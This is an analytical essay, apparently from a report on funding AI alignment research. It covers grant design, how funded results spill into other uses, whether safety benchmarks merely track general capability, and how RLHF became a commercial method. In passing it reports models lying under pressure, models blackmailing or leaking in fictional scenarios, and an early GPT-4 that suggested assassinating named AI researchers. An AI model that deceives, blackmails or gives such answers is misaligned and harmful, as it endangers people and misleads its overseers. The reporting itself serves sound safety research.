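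A funder can specify a narrow purpose without specifying a method. For example, it could require projects to find flaws that developers have not planted, but let applicants choose whether to use interpretability, behavioural tests or mathematics. The result for less specific topics gives this approach some support, but only indirectly, because the Air Force's open competitions relaxed the purpose and the method together, so we can't tell which mattered more.

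Another reason to expect smaller gains in alignment is that most alignment programmes have no purchasing budget. Air Force awards carry an implicit promise that the military may buy the finished technology, and companies invest partly in the hope of that sale.

Other funders are also moving away from narrow calls. NIH (2026) plans to issue fewer of them, noting that some had attracted very few applications or none, which wasted staff time. It will keep targeted calls for cases of strong programme need and otherwise intends to rely on broad announcements and a public list of topics that interest it. Myers's results would predict that a call receives no applications when no researchers already work on similar topics.

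### What happens when a funder excludes a kind of work

A funder can refuse to pay for work it does not want instead of attracting researchers to a topic. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem-cell research to existing cell lines. American scientists could still create and study new lines, but not with federal money.

In "Growing Stem Cells" (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern used citations to compare how much follow-on research American scientists produced after the policy with the level expected from earlier patterns and research elsewhere. American output was 35% to 40% below that level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then shrank. Researchers at elite American institutions and those with partners abroad drove the recovery.

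The exclusion had a large effect at first, even though it banned no research. The effect weakened because scientists who could turn to rich donors or foreign collaborators did so. California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research in 2004, but most of that money arrived too late to explain the start of the rebound. The lasting change was partly in who did the work, since scientists without such donors or collaborators had fewer ways around the rule.

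Excluding capabilities research from an alignment programme would keep public money from subsidizing it but would do very little to slow it, because it has far more private funding than stem-cell research had in 2001. The federal rule was also easier to apply than an alignment funder's would be, because it depended on whether a cell line existed on the date of the announcement. Two honest reviewers can disagree about whether a better training signal counts as alignment.

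Scientists who lose money sometimes change topic. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examined American scientists who had worked with colleagues in China and who had more trouble getting funding as relations between the two countries worsened. They became markedly more likely to shift topics. Those who kept their old topics lost more funding than comparable scientists without such ties, while those who shifted had a slight advantage in total funding.

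This is weaker evidence than a cutoff in a ranking, because scientists chose for themselves whether to shift, and the more adaptable ones may have been better at raising money anyway. It suggests that losing support can make people change topics when a modest new grant would not. But losing support only gives them a reason to leave their old topic, and a funder has no guarantee that they will choose the one it prefers. Moving also puts them at a disadvantage, since they know less about the new field and its audience may be slow to recognize their work.

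### Larger grants and longer ones

Perhaps a funder could change researchers' behaviour through the size and length of its grants rather than their topic. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (Myers and Tham, 2023) tests this on a nationally representative sample of American professors. Myers and Tham presented each professor with a hypothetical grant of random size and length and asked how it would change their research. The possible answers were to take on riskier projects, work faster, choose projects less related to current work, enlarge existing projects, or make results more accurate and reliable.

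Researchers choose which real grants to apply for, so a long grant with adventurous winners may simply have attracted adventurous people. The survey avoided this problem by assigning offers to professors at random.

Changing a grant's size or length by a realistic amount, around 15% to 30%, changed the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. Longer grants also reduced the emphasis on speed. Neither size nor length affected the emphasis on accuracy and reliability, which is unfortunate for alignment funders, since careful checking is much of what they want to fund.

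Larger grants made professors more likely to expand their existing work and less likely to explore new directions. The effect was small, but it is evidence against the hope that a generous award will free a researcher to try something new.

Myers and Tham also asked what professors would give up for more time. They described the value of a grant of amount A and duration D as

v = α × A^γ × D^(1−γ)

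and estimated γ at about 0.8. A 1% larger grant is then worth about four times as much to a researcher as a 1% longer one. The average professor would give up only about $50,000 for an extra year. A funder that offers long, small grants in the hope of encouraging patient safety work may therefore find that many good applicants prefer to go elsewhere.

The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and people may misjudge what they would do. The professors could also spend the grants on any project, so the survey does not show how they would respond to a contract with a required topic. Still, the results fit what happened at the NIH. The terms of a grant have more influence on who wants it than on what the winner does with it. For an alignment funder, this makes choosing recipients more important than fine-tuning the award.

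### Who could move into alignment, and at what price

No comparable estimate seems to exist for researchers moving into AI safety. The UK's Alignment Project has attracted far more applications than it could fund, but this demand doesn't show that researchers changed direction, since the most eager applicants to any call are those already working on something close to it. Detecting a change would require comparing the papers that funded and rejected applicants wrote before and after the funding decisions.

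The people closest to alignment include interpretability researchers, specialists in training models on human preferences, and those who test models for unexpected failures. They are the cheapest to recruit, but they are also close to capabilities, so the risk of displacement is highest with them. Mathematicians, complexity theorists and economists who study incentives are further away. They would cost more to attract, but fewer of them have a product plan they could describe as safety research.

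The extra cost might be worth it if nearby laboratories would have done most of the work anyway. Suppose a nearby laboratory will take on an alignment project for £250,000 a year, and that Myers's fourfold figure applies to a group one standard deviation further away. A budget of £1 million then pays for four nearby projects or one by the outsiders. If all the projects are equally good and the outsiders would not have done the work without the funding, they are better value when less than a quarter of the nearby work is additional. The threshold is lower if newcomers are slow to become productive, which they probably are.

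The funder cannot easily pay outsiders four times as much in the same competition, because insiders will apply for the larger awards too. It would need a separate stream for newcomers, with some check on applicants' publication records.

The cost of getting researchers to switch fields should also rise as the programme grows. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) suggests that particle physicists moved into dark matter largely because it extended what they already knew, while modified gravity, the rival explanation, would have used little of their expertise. It also notes that costs rise as a field needs more people to switch, because the later ones are less suited to the move. The first few million pounds for alignment will mostly go to people who need to change little, so a funder that estimates the cost of expansion from its first round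 will probably underestimate it.

Funders may be able to attract researchers more cheaply by offering small, almost guaranteed starter grants to qualified people from other fields and holding competitions only for the larger follow-on funding. Myers's fourfold increase refers to expected funding, which depends on the chance of winning as well as the size of the award. Dinerstein puts the chance of success in an RFA at about one in five. If researchers respond only to the expected amount, a near-certain grant is worth about as much to them as one five times its size at those odds. Nobody has tested this approach in alignment, but the professors in the survey were at least somewhat more inclined to explore with smaller grants.

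Switching topics may also be easier in machine learning than in biomedicine. Myers points out that a single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and that a scientist who changes topic may need several. A machine-learning researcher who moves from speeding up models to looking for hidden flaws in them can often keep the same processors, software and openly available models, and much of the knowledge carries over.

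Other barriers to switching remain. Myers lists scientists' tastes, reputations and specialized ways of thinking, and AI companies offer salaries and computing power that few public grants can match. A complexity theorist who turns to alignment also needs a year or two to learn how modern AI systems behave, and not having to buy lab equipment doesn't shorten that. The biomedical figures therefore probably overstate the cost of moving researchers within machine learning by more than they overstate the cost of bringing researchers in from outside it.

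A laboratory that needed no new equipment to start on interpretability can return to making models faster without buying any, even halfway through the grant. It can also tailor an application to the call without committing itself to much. In biomedicine, a team that has bought a specialized instrument has a reason to keep using it. An alignment funder can't rely on such sunk costs, so it has more reason to check on the work during the grant and again a few years after it ends.

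## Tracing studies of where funded results end up

Economists have traced grants to the resulting papers and patents, mostly in medicine and energy, to measure how often research results spill over into other uses. In both fields, results are regularly used outside the topic they were funded under, and there is little sign that funding narrower topics prevents this.

### From a grant to a company's patent

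Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, followed more than 150,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2005. Scientists name the grants that supported them in their papers, and companies that apply for patents list the papers their inventions draw on. The researchers could therefore link a patent to a grant if it cited a paper acknowledging that grant, whatever the patent was for and however long it took. For example, if a patent on a stent for blocked arteries cited research funded by a diabetes grant, they would link it to that grant. Earlier studies mostly compared spending on a disease with later progress against the same disease, so they would have missed this connection.

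By 2012, 43% of the grants had produced a paper that a patent cited, often after a long wait. Of the grants awarded in the early 1980s, only about 20% had a paper cited by a patent within ten years.

A citation doesn't prove that the grant caused the patent, because governments and companies often put money into the same promising fields. The success of Gleevec, a leukaemia drug that came out of research on signals inside cells, gave both a reason to spend more on cell signalling. Patents in that field might have risen even if the NIH had added no money. To separate the effect of the grants from the effect of a field's promise, Azoulay and colleagues needed differences in funding that came from chance.

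They found them in the way the NIH ranks applications. A committee of scientists that covers one field, such as cell signalling, scores the applications in that field, whichever disease they concern. The institute responsible for a disease, such as the National Cancer Institute, then funds its applications in order of their rank within their own committee until the money runs out. An application's position therefore depends partly on how strong the competition in its committee was that year, and two applications of similar merit can land on opposite sides of the cutoff. The calculation goes as follows:

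1. Treat each combination of a disease, a scientific field and a year as one research area, for example cancer and cell signalling in 1995.
2. Take the 25 applications just above each institute's cutoff and the 25 just below it.
3. Assume that chance decides which of these win. An area with n applications in this window should then expect n/2 of them to succeed.
4. Subtract the expected funding from the actual funding:

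windfall = actual funding in the window − (n / 2) × average award

In the paper's illustration, cell signalling and tumour physiology each have five cancer applications near the cutoff, each worth $2 million. Five of the ten are funded, so each area should expect $5 million. Cell signalling wins two grants and gets $4 million, a windfall of minus $1 million, while tumour physiology wins three and gets $6 million, a windfall of plus $1 million. The researchers then estimated how many more patents followed in areas with positive windfalls, holding constant the number of applications near the cutoff and their scores. If windfalls reflected lasting excitement about a field, they would have predicted the area's funding in the year before or after, but they did not.

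An extra $10 million in NIH funding produced about 2.3 more company patents that cited the funded work. But companies might have done that work themselves without that money. The researchers therefore also counted every company patent that drew on research on similar subjects, whoever had funded it. If public money had only replaced private money, this total would not have risen. It rose by 2.7 patents per $10 million, or about one for every two or three grants, though the 95% range is wide, from about zero to a little over five. A simpler comparison that does not rely on windfalls gives 3.6, with a smaller margin of error relative to its size.

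About half of the additional patents were for a disease other than the one the money was meant for, and the evidence doesn't allow a more exact figure. With the windfall method, $10 million led to 1.4 more patents for the funded disease and 2.2 for other diseases. The simpler comparison gives 2.7 and 2.3, which puts the funded disease ahead. Neither pair adds up to the estimated total, so the numbers can't be treated as precise shares of it.

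"Disease" is also a loose term here, since it means the research area of an NIH institute. A breast cancer discovery that is later used for leukaemia counts as on target because the National Cancer Institute covers both. Conversely, three institutes in the sample support general science or tools instead of particular diseases, so a patent may count as off target even if it uses their work exactly as they hoped. Each patent is assigned to the institute that funded the most of the papers it cites, although the average linked patent draws on work from seven institutes.

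Results can cross between diseases because the NIH's divisions don't match those in biology. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of a cancer grant for studying cell division in frog embryos. The results could also help people who work on tissue regeneration.

### Whether a narrower call keeps results on topic

The NIH patent study left out RFAs, the agency's targeted calls, so it covers research whose topics scientists mostly chose themselves. A funder might hope that a narrow call would produce fewer results outside its topic. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) included RFAs and looked at papers, where departures from the topic show up sooner than in patents.

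The NIH labels its grants with standard categories, currently 293, covering diseases, conditions and research areas, but it does not label the papers that result. Aslan and colleagues therefore trained a text classifier, a program that learns which words go with which category, on NIH grant abstracts with their official labels. Rare words count for more than common ones, as in the study of who applied for RFAs.

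The researchers kept back a tenth of the grant abstracts to test the program on text it had not seen. Since most abstracts have several labels, an answer can be partly right, and one of their scores measures the overlap between two sets of labels:

J = (labels in both sets) / (labels in either set)

If the NIH chose cancer, genetics and ageing, and the program chose cancer, genetics and nutrition, they share two of the four labels, so J is 0.5. The program scored 0.8 on the test abstracts. The researchers then ran it on the papers from more than 90,000 grants, producing about 1.25 million grant-paper pairs.

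In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant did not. Some categories are near-duplicates, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and merging similar ones into 32 groups lowered the figure to 58%. But only 13% of papers shared no category with their grant. Most papers covered at least part of what the grant was for, and many also covered something else.

Some of the unexpected labels are the program's mistakes. To allow for this, the researchers randomly deleted unexpected labels at the rate at which the program wrongly assigns each one, and the 70% fell to 66%. They also had two experts classify the diseases in 38 pairs of grant and paper abstracts without knowing which grant went with which paper. The program had found an unexpected disease category in 19 of the pairs, and the experts' classification agreed in 18. In the other 19 pairs, where the program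 had found none, the experts' classification showed a change of disease in four, so in this small sample the program missed more changes of disease than it wrongly reported.

The way scientists credit grants is a bigger reason to suspect that the rates are too high. The 1.25 million pairs contain only about 716,000 different papers, because many papers acknowledge several grants. A scientist with one grant for cancer and another for diabetes may thank both in a paper about diabetes, which then looks like a departure from the cancer grant. Scientists are also motivated to credit too many papers to a grant, since a long list helps when they apply to renew it. The grant probably contributed little to some of the papers in the 13%.

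Papers from RFA grants were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to have an unexpected category, or about 3 points after allowing for the type of grant. Aslan and colleagues stress that their results are descriptive, not causal. The NIH may use RFAs for subjects that are already unpredictable, and relabelling could also produce the gap. The data can't separate these explanations, but they are evidence against the idea that a narrow call keeps results on topic. The NIH already pays a premium to draw scientists toward its RFA topics, and the extra money doesn't seem to keep their results on those topics.

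Each additional year between the start of the grant and the paper raised the chance of an unexpected category by a little under 1 percentage point. This slow increase could reflect either drift or ordinary scientific progress. Grants with more categories had fewer surprises, almost by construction, because a broad description covers more of the possible results. A funder that copies this method could therefore improve its apparent record by describing its grants more vaguely.

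If narrow topics do not contain results, perhaps the type of research matters more. A cautious alignment funder might favour theory over tools, expecting companies to have less use for it. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, tested a similar idea on 365,380 NIH grants. Private patents cited research from 31% of them, nearly four times the share that led to a patent directly. (The 43% in the other patent study comes from a more selective sample of grants.)

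How applied a grant was made little difference:

- Patents cited research from 35% of grants that focused on a disease and 30% of grants that did not.
- Research on patients and research without them had almost identical rates.
- RFA grants had about the same rate as grants whose topics scientists proposed.
- Even research on simple organisms, with no disease in view, was almost as likely to be cited as research on animals closer to humans.

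In medicine, then, a funder could not have kept its results away from industry by choosing basic research, though it might have delayed their use. Over the 25 years that Li and colleagues covered, research without a disease focus seemed to take longer to contribute to approved drugs. A delay would help an alignment funder who cares about when dangerous capabilities arrive, but it would also delay the safety benefits.

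### Uses that leave no citation

Citation trails miss what companies learn from conversations, new staff and papers that build on other papers. Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, developed a method that doesn't need documented links. They studied US Department of Energy grants to small companies, typically between $150,000 and $1 million. The department announces narrow topics and asks companies to invent something specific, so this research is highly directed.

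The method starts from the patent system's own map of technology, which has about 10,000 classes. Myers and Lanahan compared the wording of each funding topic with the wording of earlier patents in each class, which told them which classes a topic was close to. They then estimated how patenting by anyone in a class responded to grant money for nearby topics. In simplified form,

expected patents = exp(β log K + τ + ω)

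where K is the grant money that has accumulated for topics near the class, τ captures trends that affect all technologies in a given year, and ω is everything else that makes this technology promising. If K rises by 1%, patents rise by about β%. The difficulty is ω, because the department may choose topics where progress was coming anyway.

State matching policies made funding vary partly by chance. Some states automatically add between 25% and 100% to any federal award that a local company wins. Six states did so in 2006 and 16 in 2017. If two technologies receive the same federal funding, but the winners in one of them happen to be in matching states, that technology gets more money in total. The extra money has little to do with the technology's prospects, since the states adopted these policies to help young companies in general.

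For every patent that a grant recipient produced, other inventors produced three more, many of them in areas substantially different from the ones the grants targeted. According to Myers's lecture slides on the study, each $1 million led to about 2.9 patents, including those by other inventors. Of these, 37% closely matched the funded topic, 40% matched it moderately and 23% only weakly. Myers also estimates in the slides that tracing citations would miss about half of the spillovers.

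The split by topic depends heavily on where the line for a close match falls. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published results from an earlier version of the analysis in the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* of a report on the programme. It counts patents by American inventors under a strict and a loose definition of what matches a topic:

| | Close matches only | All matches, including weak ones |
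|---|---|---|
| Grant money per patent by recipients | $3.5 million | $1.05 million |
| Grant money per patent by all US inventors | $2.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Patents by others for each one by a recipient | 0.5 | 2.5 |

These costs imply that only about an eighth of the patents closely matched the topic, compared with 37% in the later slides. The two versions cover different inventors and may define a close match differently, so neither share is very reliable on its own. The contrast between the columns is more informative, since it shows that few outsiders followed the recipients toward the department's exact goal, while far more patented something loosely related. A funder who counts only results close to its goal will therefore find them several times more expensive than the programme's overall output suggests.

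A funder's options depend on how knowledge reaches companies. *From Public Labs to Private Firms* examined how nearby companies responded to a jump in funding for clusters of academic laboratories. The most exposed quarter of companies raised their research effort by 20% relative to the least exposed quarter. This effect came mainly through contracts between companies and public laboratories, and less through staff moves and informal contacts. A funder can't control who reads a paper, but it can require a laboratory to disclose its contracts with AI companies, and it can set conditions on them.

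### Why 13%, 50%, 70% and three to one can all be right

These headline rates look inconsistent until one asks what each of them counts.

| Rate | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (58% with similar categories merged) | Papers with at least one category that the grant lacked | All pairs of an NIH grant and a paper |
| 13% (11% merged) | Papers with no category in common with the grant | The same pairs |
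| About 50% | Extra company patents mainly for another disease | Extra company patents that NIH money produced |
| 3 to 1 | Extra patents by everyone except the recipients | Patents by recipients of energy grants |
| 31% | Grants whose research a private patent cited | All NIH grants in the sample |

Suppose the laboratory with the £1 million feature tool publishes ten papers. Three are only about interpretability, six are also about making models cheaper to run, and one is only about cheaper models. By the first measure, 70% of the papers contain something unexpected. By the second, 10% are off target. Now suppose that four patents result, one held by the laboratory and three by other companies. Two are for auditing products and two are for faster training, so half serve another purpose.

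The three-to-one ratio is the easiest figure to misread because it sorts patents by owner, not purpose. A rival's patent on a better auditing tool counts as spillover, even though the funder would welcome it. If the funded laboratory patents a faster training method, that counts as an ordinary result of the grant. To find out how much went off topic, a funder needs the separate split of patents by how close they are to the grant's topic.

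The patent rates also leave out unpatented results, which is a serious gap for AI, where useful ideas often spread as papers and code. A few patents also matter far more than the rest, so nearly all the value could have gone to the funded disease, or nearly none of it, even with a rate of 50%.

No study here measures harm, since economists generally count spillovers as benefits. Clancy's *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* observes that unanticipated beneficiaries often gain more from research than the intended ones do. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) presents the three-to-one ratio as a sign of how much good research funding does. An alignment funder would regret only the results that advance capabilities, and none of the rates separates out a comparable subset.

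### Would alignment research leak more, or matter less?

Funders have good reason to expect more leakage in AI than in medicine. Cancer and diabetes research often draw on the same basic biology, but they serve different patients and markets. Alignment and capabilities researchers often work on the same models with the same methods, and may work for the same company. *The Roots of Agricultural Innovation*, by Clancy, Heisey and colleagues, traced the ideas behind American farming patents and found that more than half came from outside agriculture, mostly from fields close to it. This figure measures where patented ideas came from, so it can't be compared with rates that measure where the results of grants ended up. But it suggests that knowledge moves most easily between closely related fields, and capabilities is the field closest to alignment.

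Alignment results can also reach AI companies easily, because the companies hire alignment researchers and pay for academic work, the two main routes in the study of public laboratories. AI companies can also apply results faster than drug companies, which may need a decade to turn a finding into a product. An engineer can try a published training method as soon as the code is available.

The counterargument is that even if leaks are common, they may change little, because AI companies with very large research budgets would soon have found many of the same results themselves.

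Medicine offers a partial test of the argument that companies would have found publicly funded results anyway, and the evidence there goes against it. In 2008, drug and biotechnology companies paid for 52% of American medical research, against 28% from the NIH. If they would have found everything anyway, extra NIH money would not have raised the total number of patents, but Azoulay and colleagues found that it probably did. So a large private research budget does not by itself make public results redundant. However, the gap between private and public spending is far greater in AI, and for improvements that companies are already pursuing, most public results would probably arrive only slightly ahead of private ones.

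The two arguments concern different quantities, which a simple formula keeps apart. The expected boost that one grant gives to capabilities is roughly

e = p × s × (1 − q)

where p is the chance that somebody uses the result for capabilities, s is how much it would then improve them, and q is the chance that companies would have found it at about the same time anyway. In the earlier illustration, a £1 million grant stopped raising the ratio of alignment to capabilities once e passed 0.5%. Suppose p is one half and s is 1%, which would be a very good result for a single grant. If companies would never have found the idea, e is 0.5% and the grant only breaks even. If there is a 90% chance that they would have, e is 0.05% and the grant passes easily.

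Shared models and staff raise p, and large private budgets raise q. Which effect is larger probably varies by project. Work on cheaper or more accurate training signals is likely to have a high p and a high q, because companies want such signals and are looking for them. A leak then does little damage, but displacement is a serious risk. A new way of understanding what models compute might have a lower p, but if nobody else was pursuing it, q is also low, and almost none of the damage from a leak would have happened anyway.

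The tracing methods could help a funder estimate p. It could label its grants and the resulting papers as Aslan and colleagues did, with capabilities as one of the categories, and count how often a paper gets that label when its grant did not. The funder cannot estimate q from citations. It would have to ask its reviewers, before making the award, who else is working on the same idea and how close they are.

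## Whether alignment and interpretability work has advanced capabilities

Economists have traced NIH grants to company patents, but nobody seems to have traced alignment grants to AI products. The evidence from AI itself consists of measurements on finished models and histories of particular methods. The measurements show that more capable models tend to score higher on many safety tests. The histories include one alignment method that became central to commercial AI and a handful of interpretability findings that helped engineers in smaller ways.

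### A score for general ability

Researchers usually report progress on safety as a higher score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Some of these scores rise whenever a developer trains a bigger model, even if nobody has worked on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how common this was in 26 chat models of the time:

1. They collected every model's scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled the scores so that each benchmark had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
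2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. If B_ij is the rescaled score of model i on benchmark j and w_j is the weight, then

capabilities score of model i = Σ_j w_j × B_ij

3. They expressed every safety measure so that higher meant safer, and calculated its rank correlation with the capabilities score. A value of 100% means that both put the models in the same order, 0% that the orders are unrelated, and −100% that they are opposite.

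The single capabilities score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Those benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar correlation is hard to distinguish from another capabilities benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations under 40% as low.

| What the benchmark rewards | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
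|---|---|---|
| Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognizing everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes | CrowS-Pairs | 29% |
| Resisting human-written jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety rules) | HarmBench | −31% |
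| Avoiding harm in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with general ability, including tests of moral knowledge but not tests of how models tend to behave. They warn against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation.

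The formula behind a score can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure is the Brier score, where lower is better. For answers that a model gives with confidence C and gets right a fraction p of the time, it is

Brier score = (p − C)² + p(1 − p)

The first term of the Brier score is calibration error, and the second shrinks as a good model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. Another is 90% confident and right 80% of the time. It is overconfident, yet it has a better Brier score of 0.17. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between Brier scores and accuracy, against 20.1% for a measure based on calibration error alone.

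The danger for a funder is capabilities research relabelled as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They list grant applications among its causes, along with public relations and a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

### What later studies confirmed and disputed

The models in that study are now several generations old, but newer evidence still supports a single ability score. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied a related technique to 156 models and 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variation.

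*The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which shares several authors with the 2024 study, also found a gap between models' knowledge and their behavior. It compares models' answers under pressure to lie with their answers when asked neutrally. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate but less honest, with a rank correlation of −60% between computing power and honesty.

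Results for AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, are much less stable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models and measured general ability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model judges whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models' balanced accuracy, which counts safe and unsafe records equally, had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU. Their accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16, down from 0.85 when only nine models had been tested.

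They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Adding newer models weakened the correlation to −0.16, and it was close to zero among the newer models alone.

These swings are a reason to treat the correlations in the 2024 table as rough estimates. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 80% across 26 models is compatible with a true value from about 60% to 90%, and a correlation of 30% with one from −10% to 60%. The actual ranges are wider because models from the same company resemble each other. The high correlations are therefore fairly secure, but the low ones are weak evidence about whether a benchmark is independent of ability.

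Other studies suggest that alignment is partly separate from ability. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) tested how well 14 models work out what a user wants. Alignment scores varied almost threefold on a shopping task that all the models could do about equally well. On two harder tasks, ability explained 43% and 50% of the differences in alignment scores. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) found no relation between ability and rates of misaligned messages among 12 models in a simulated market. However, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, notes preliminary signs from several of them that more capable models misbehave more on their own or are easier to attack.

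Part of the disagreement comes from treating safety as one quantity. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 models and needed three factors to describe the differences: strictness in refusing requests, truthfulness, and handling of context-dependent harm. Strict models did well on tests of refusing harmful requests and badly on a test of answering harmless ones, so a developer could raise a model's average safety score by making it refuse more requests of every kind. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) adds that a judge might reasonably rate GPT-5 as less safe than GPT-2 simply because GPT-5 knows enough to help design a weapon.

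### Why a correlation is not a side effect

None of these studies measures whether a safety method makes a model more capable. Truthfulness scores, for example, may rise with capability because bigger models know more, even if a particular method for improving truthfulness adds nothing to capability.

A small model separates the two. Let S be a safety score, C capability, and M the amount of some safety method that a developer applies:

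S = aC + bM

C = C₀ + gM

Here C₀ is the capability the model would have without the method. Models differ enormously in C₀, so a correlation between S and C mostly reflects a, but a funder worried about side effects needs to know g. If a is large and g is zero, the benchmark is a poor measure of safety progress, but research on the method does not advance capabilities. When a is zero and g is large, the method makes models more capable even though the benchmark looks independent of capability.

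To estimate g, researchers have to compare two versions of a model that differ only in whether the method was applied. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) asked for this in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, before the correlation studies appeared. They recommended measuring a method's effects on both its safety goal and general ability, and they called unintended gains in ability "capabilities externalities".

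Anthropic has since run a test of this kind on methods that AI agents developed. The methods reduced alignment failures such as deception while preserving capability, and the best one for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) suggests checking benchmarks the same way. If changing a model's simulated personality shifts its safety score but not its general ability, the safety benchmark is probably measuring something besides ability.

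Ren and colleagues doubt that rules about holding a model constant will last. In research on models that can handle corrupted images, early measures controlled for general ability, but later work drifted toward measures that did not. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks with the control built in. These would help measure progress, but a funder would still need a comparison that holds the model constant to find out what a method does.

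Even a careful comparison covers only the abilities that someone thought to test. For example, Jha and colleagues raise the unsettled question of how often methods that reduce hallucination also increase the abilities a model would need to deceive its developers. A comparison also misses ideas that other researchers adopt later and revenue from a better product, the two effects that dominate the history of the best-known alignment method.

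### How human feedback became a commercial training method

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good outcomes, but for many tasks nobody can write down what counts as good. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind learned the reward from people. Their volunteers and contractors watched pairs of video clips of a simulated agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A neural network then learned a reward r that would explain the choices, assuming that

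P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes training an agent with a reward model learned from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. If the model gave one clip a reward one point higher than the other, it predicted that people would prefer that clip about 73% of the time. The agent practised to earn more of this reward while people kept comparing new clips. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human work.

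Researchers at OpenAI then applied the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to language. Their first attempt at summaries, in 2019, used 60,000 comparisons and produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the original. By 2020 they had better data, and people preferred summaries from a model trained on feedback to those from a model about ten times larger that had only imitated human examples.

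In 2022 the company used RLHF to make its language model GPT-3 follow instructions, in a version it called InstructGPT. The training had three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and the model learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a second network learned a reward from the rankings.
3. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model to increase the average value of

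r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the learned reward for answer y to request x, π is the probability that the new model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the model from step 1 does. The second term, with strength β, keeps the model from drifting into strange text that happens to earn a high reward.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest InstructGPT model, the third training step, reinforcement learning, took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with nearly the same method.

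Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) improved models' usefulness more than their underlying abilities. OpenAI's "GPT-4 Technical Report" compared the model before and after RLHF on a set of multiple-choice exams. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The model already had most of the knowledge, and RLHF made it easy to use.

Ease of use mattered a great deal to the industry. Guest and colleagues point out that users pay more for a more useful system, which gives its developer more to spend on the next one, and that Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after ChatGPT came out. An experiment that measured only exam scores would have missed these commercial effects.

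GPT-4 also shows that the commercial and protective parts of training can be separated. OpenAI first trained the model to be as helpful as possible, then trained it to refuse harmful requests. Guest and colleagues recount that a tester who used the earlier version found that it tried to satisfy any request. When he posed as an opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders of the field and named them. A public funder could reasonably decline to fund helpfulness training and still support research on training models to refuse harmful requests.

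Two later projects extended these methods to improve capabilities. In "Let's Verify Step by Step" (2023), OpenAI researchers had people label each step of a model's mathematical reasoning and trained a reward model on the labels. They argued that this would make reasoning safer, and it also improved the answers. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely through automatic rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek used rewards learned from preferences mainly at the end of training, to make the model more helpful and less harmful. Reinforcement learning remained central, but the largest gains in reasoning now depended less on human judgment.

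### Whether it would have come anyway

RLHF certainly advanced capabilities. The dispute is over how likely it is that companies would have found it at about the same time anyway.

Critics who think alignment researchers sped up capabilities can point to reinforcement learning from human feedback. People with an explicit interest in safety wrote the 2017 paper "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", worked out how to collect good comparisons, and built the software that made the method practical for language models. Several of them worked on it for years before it had any commercial value. A company looking only for a better product might not have funded it for that long.

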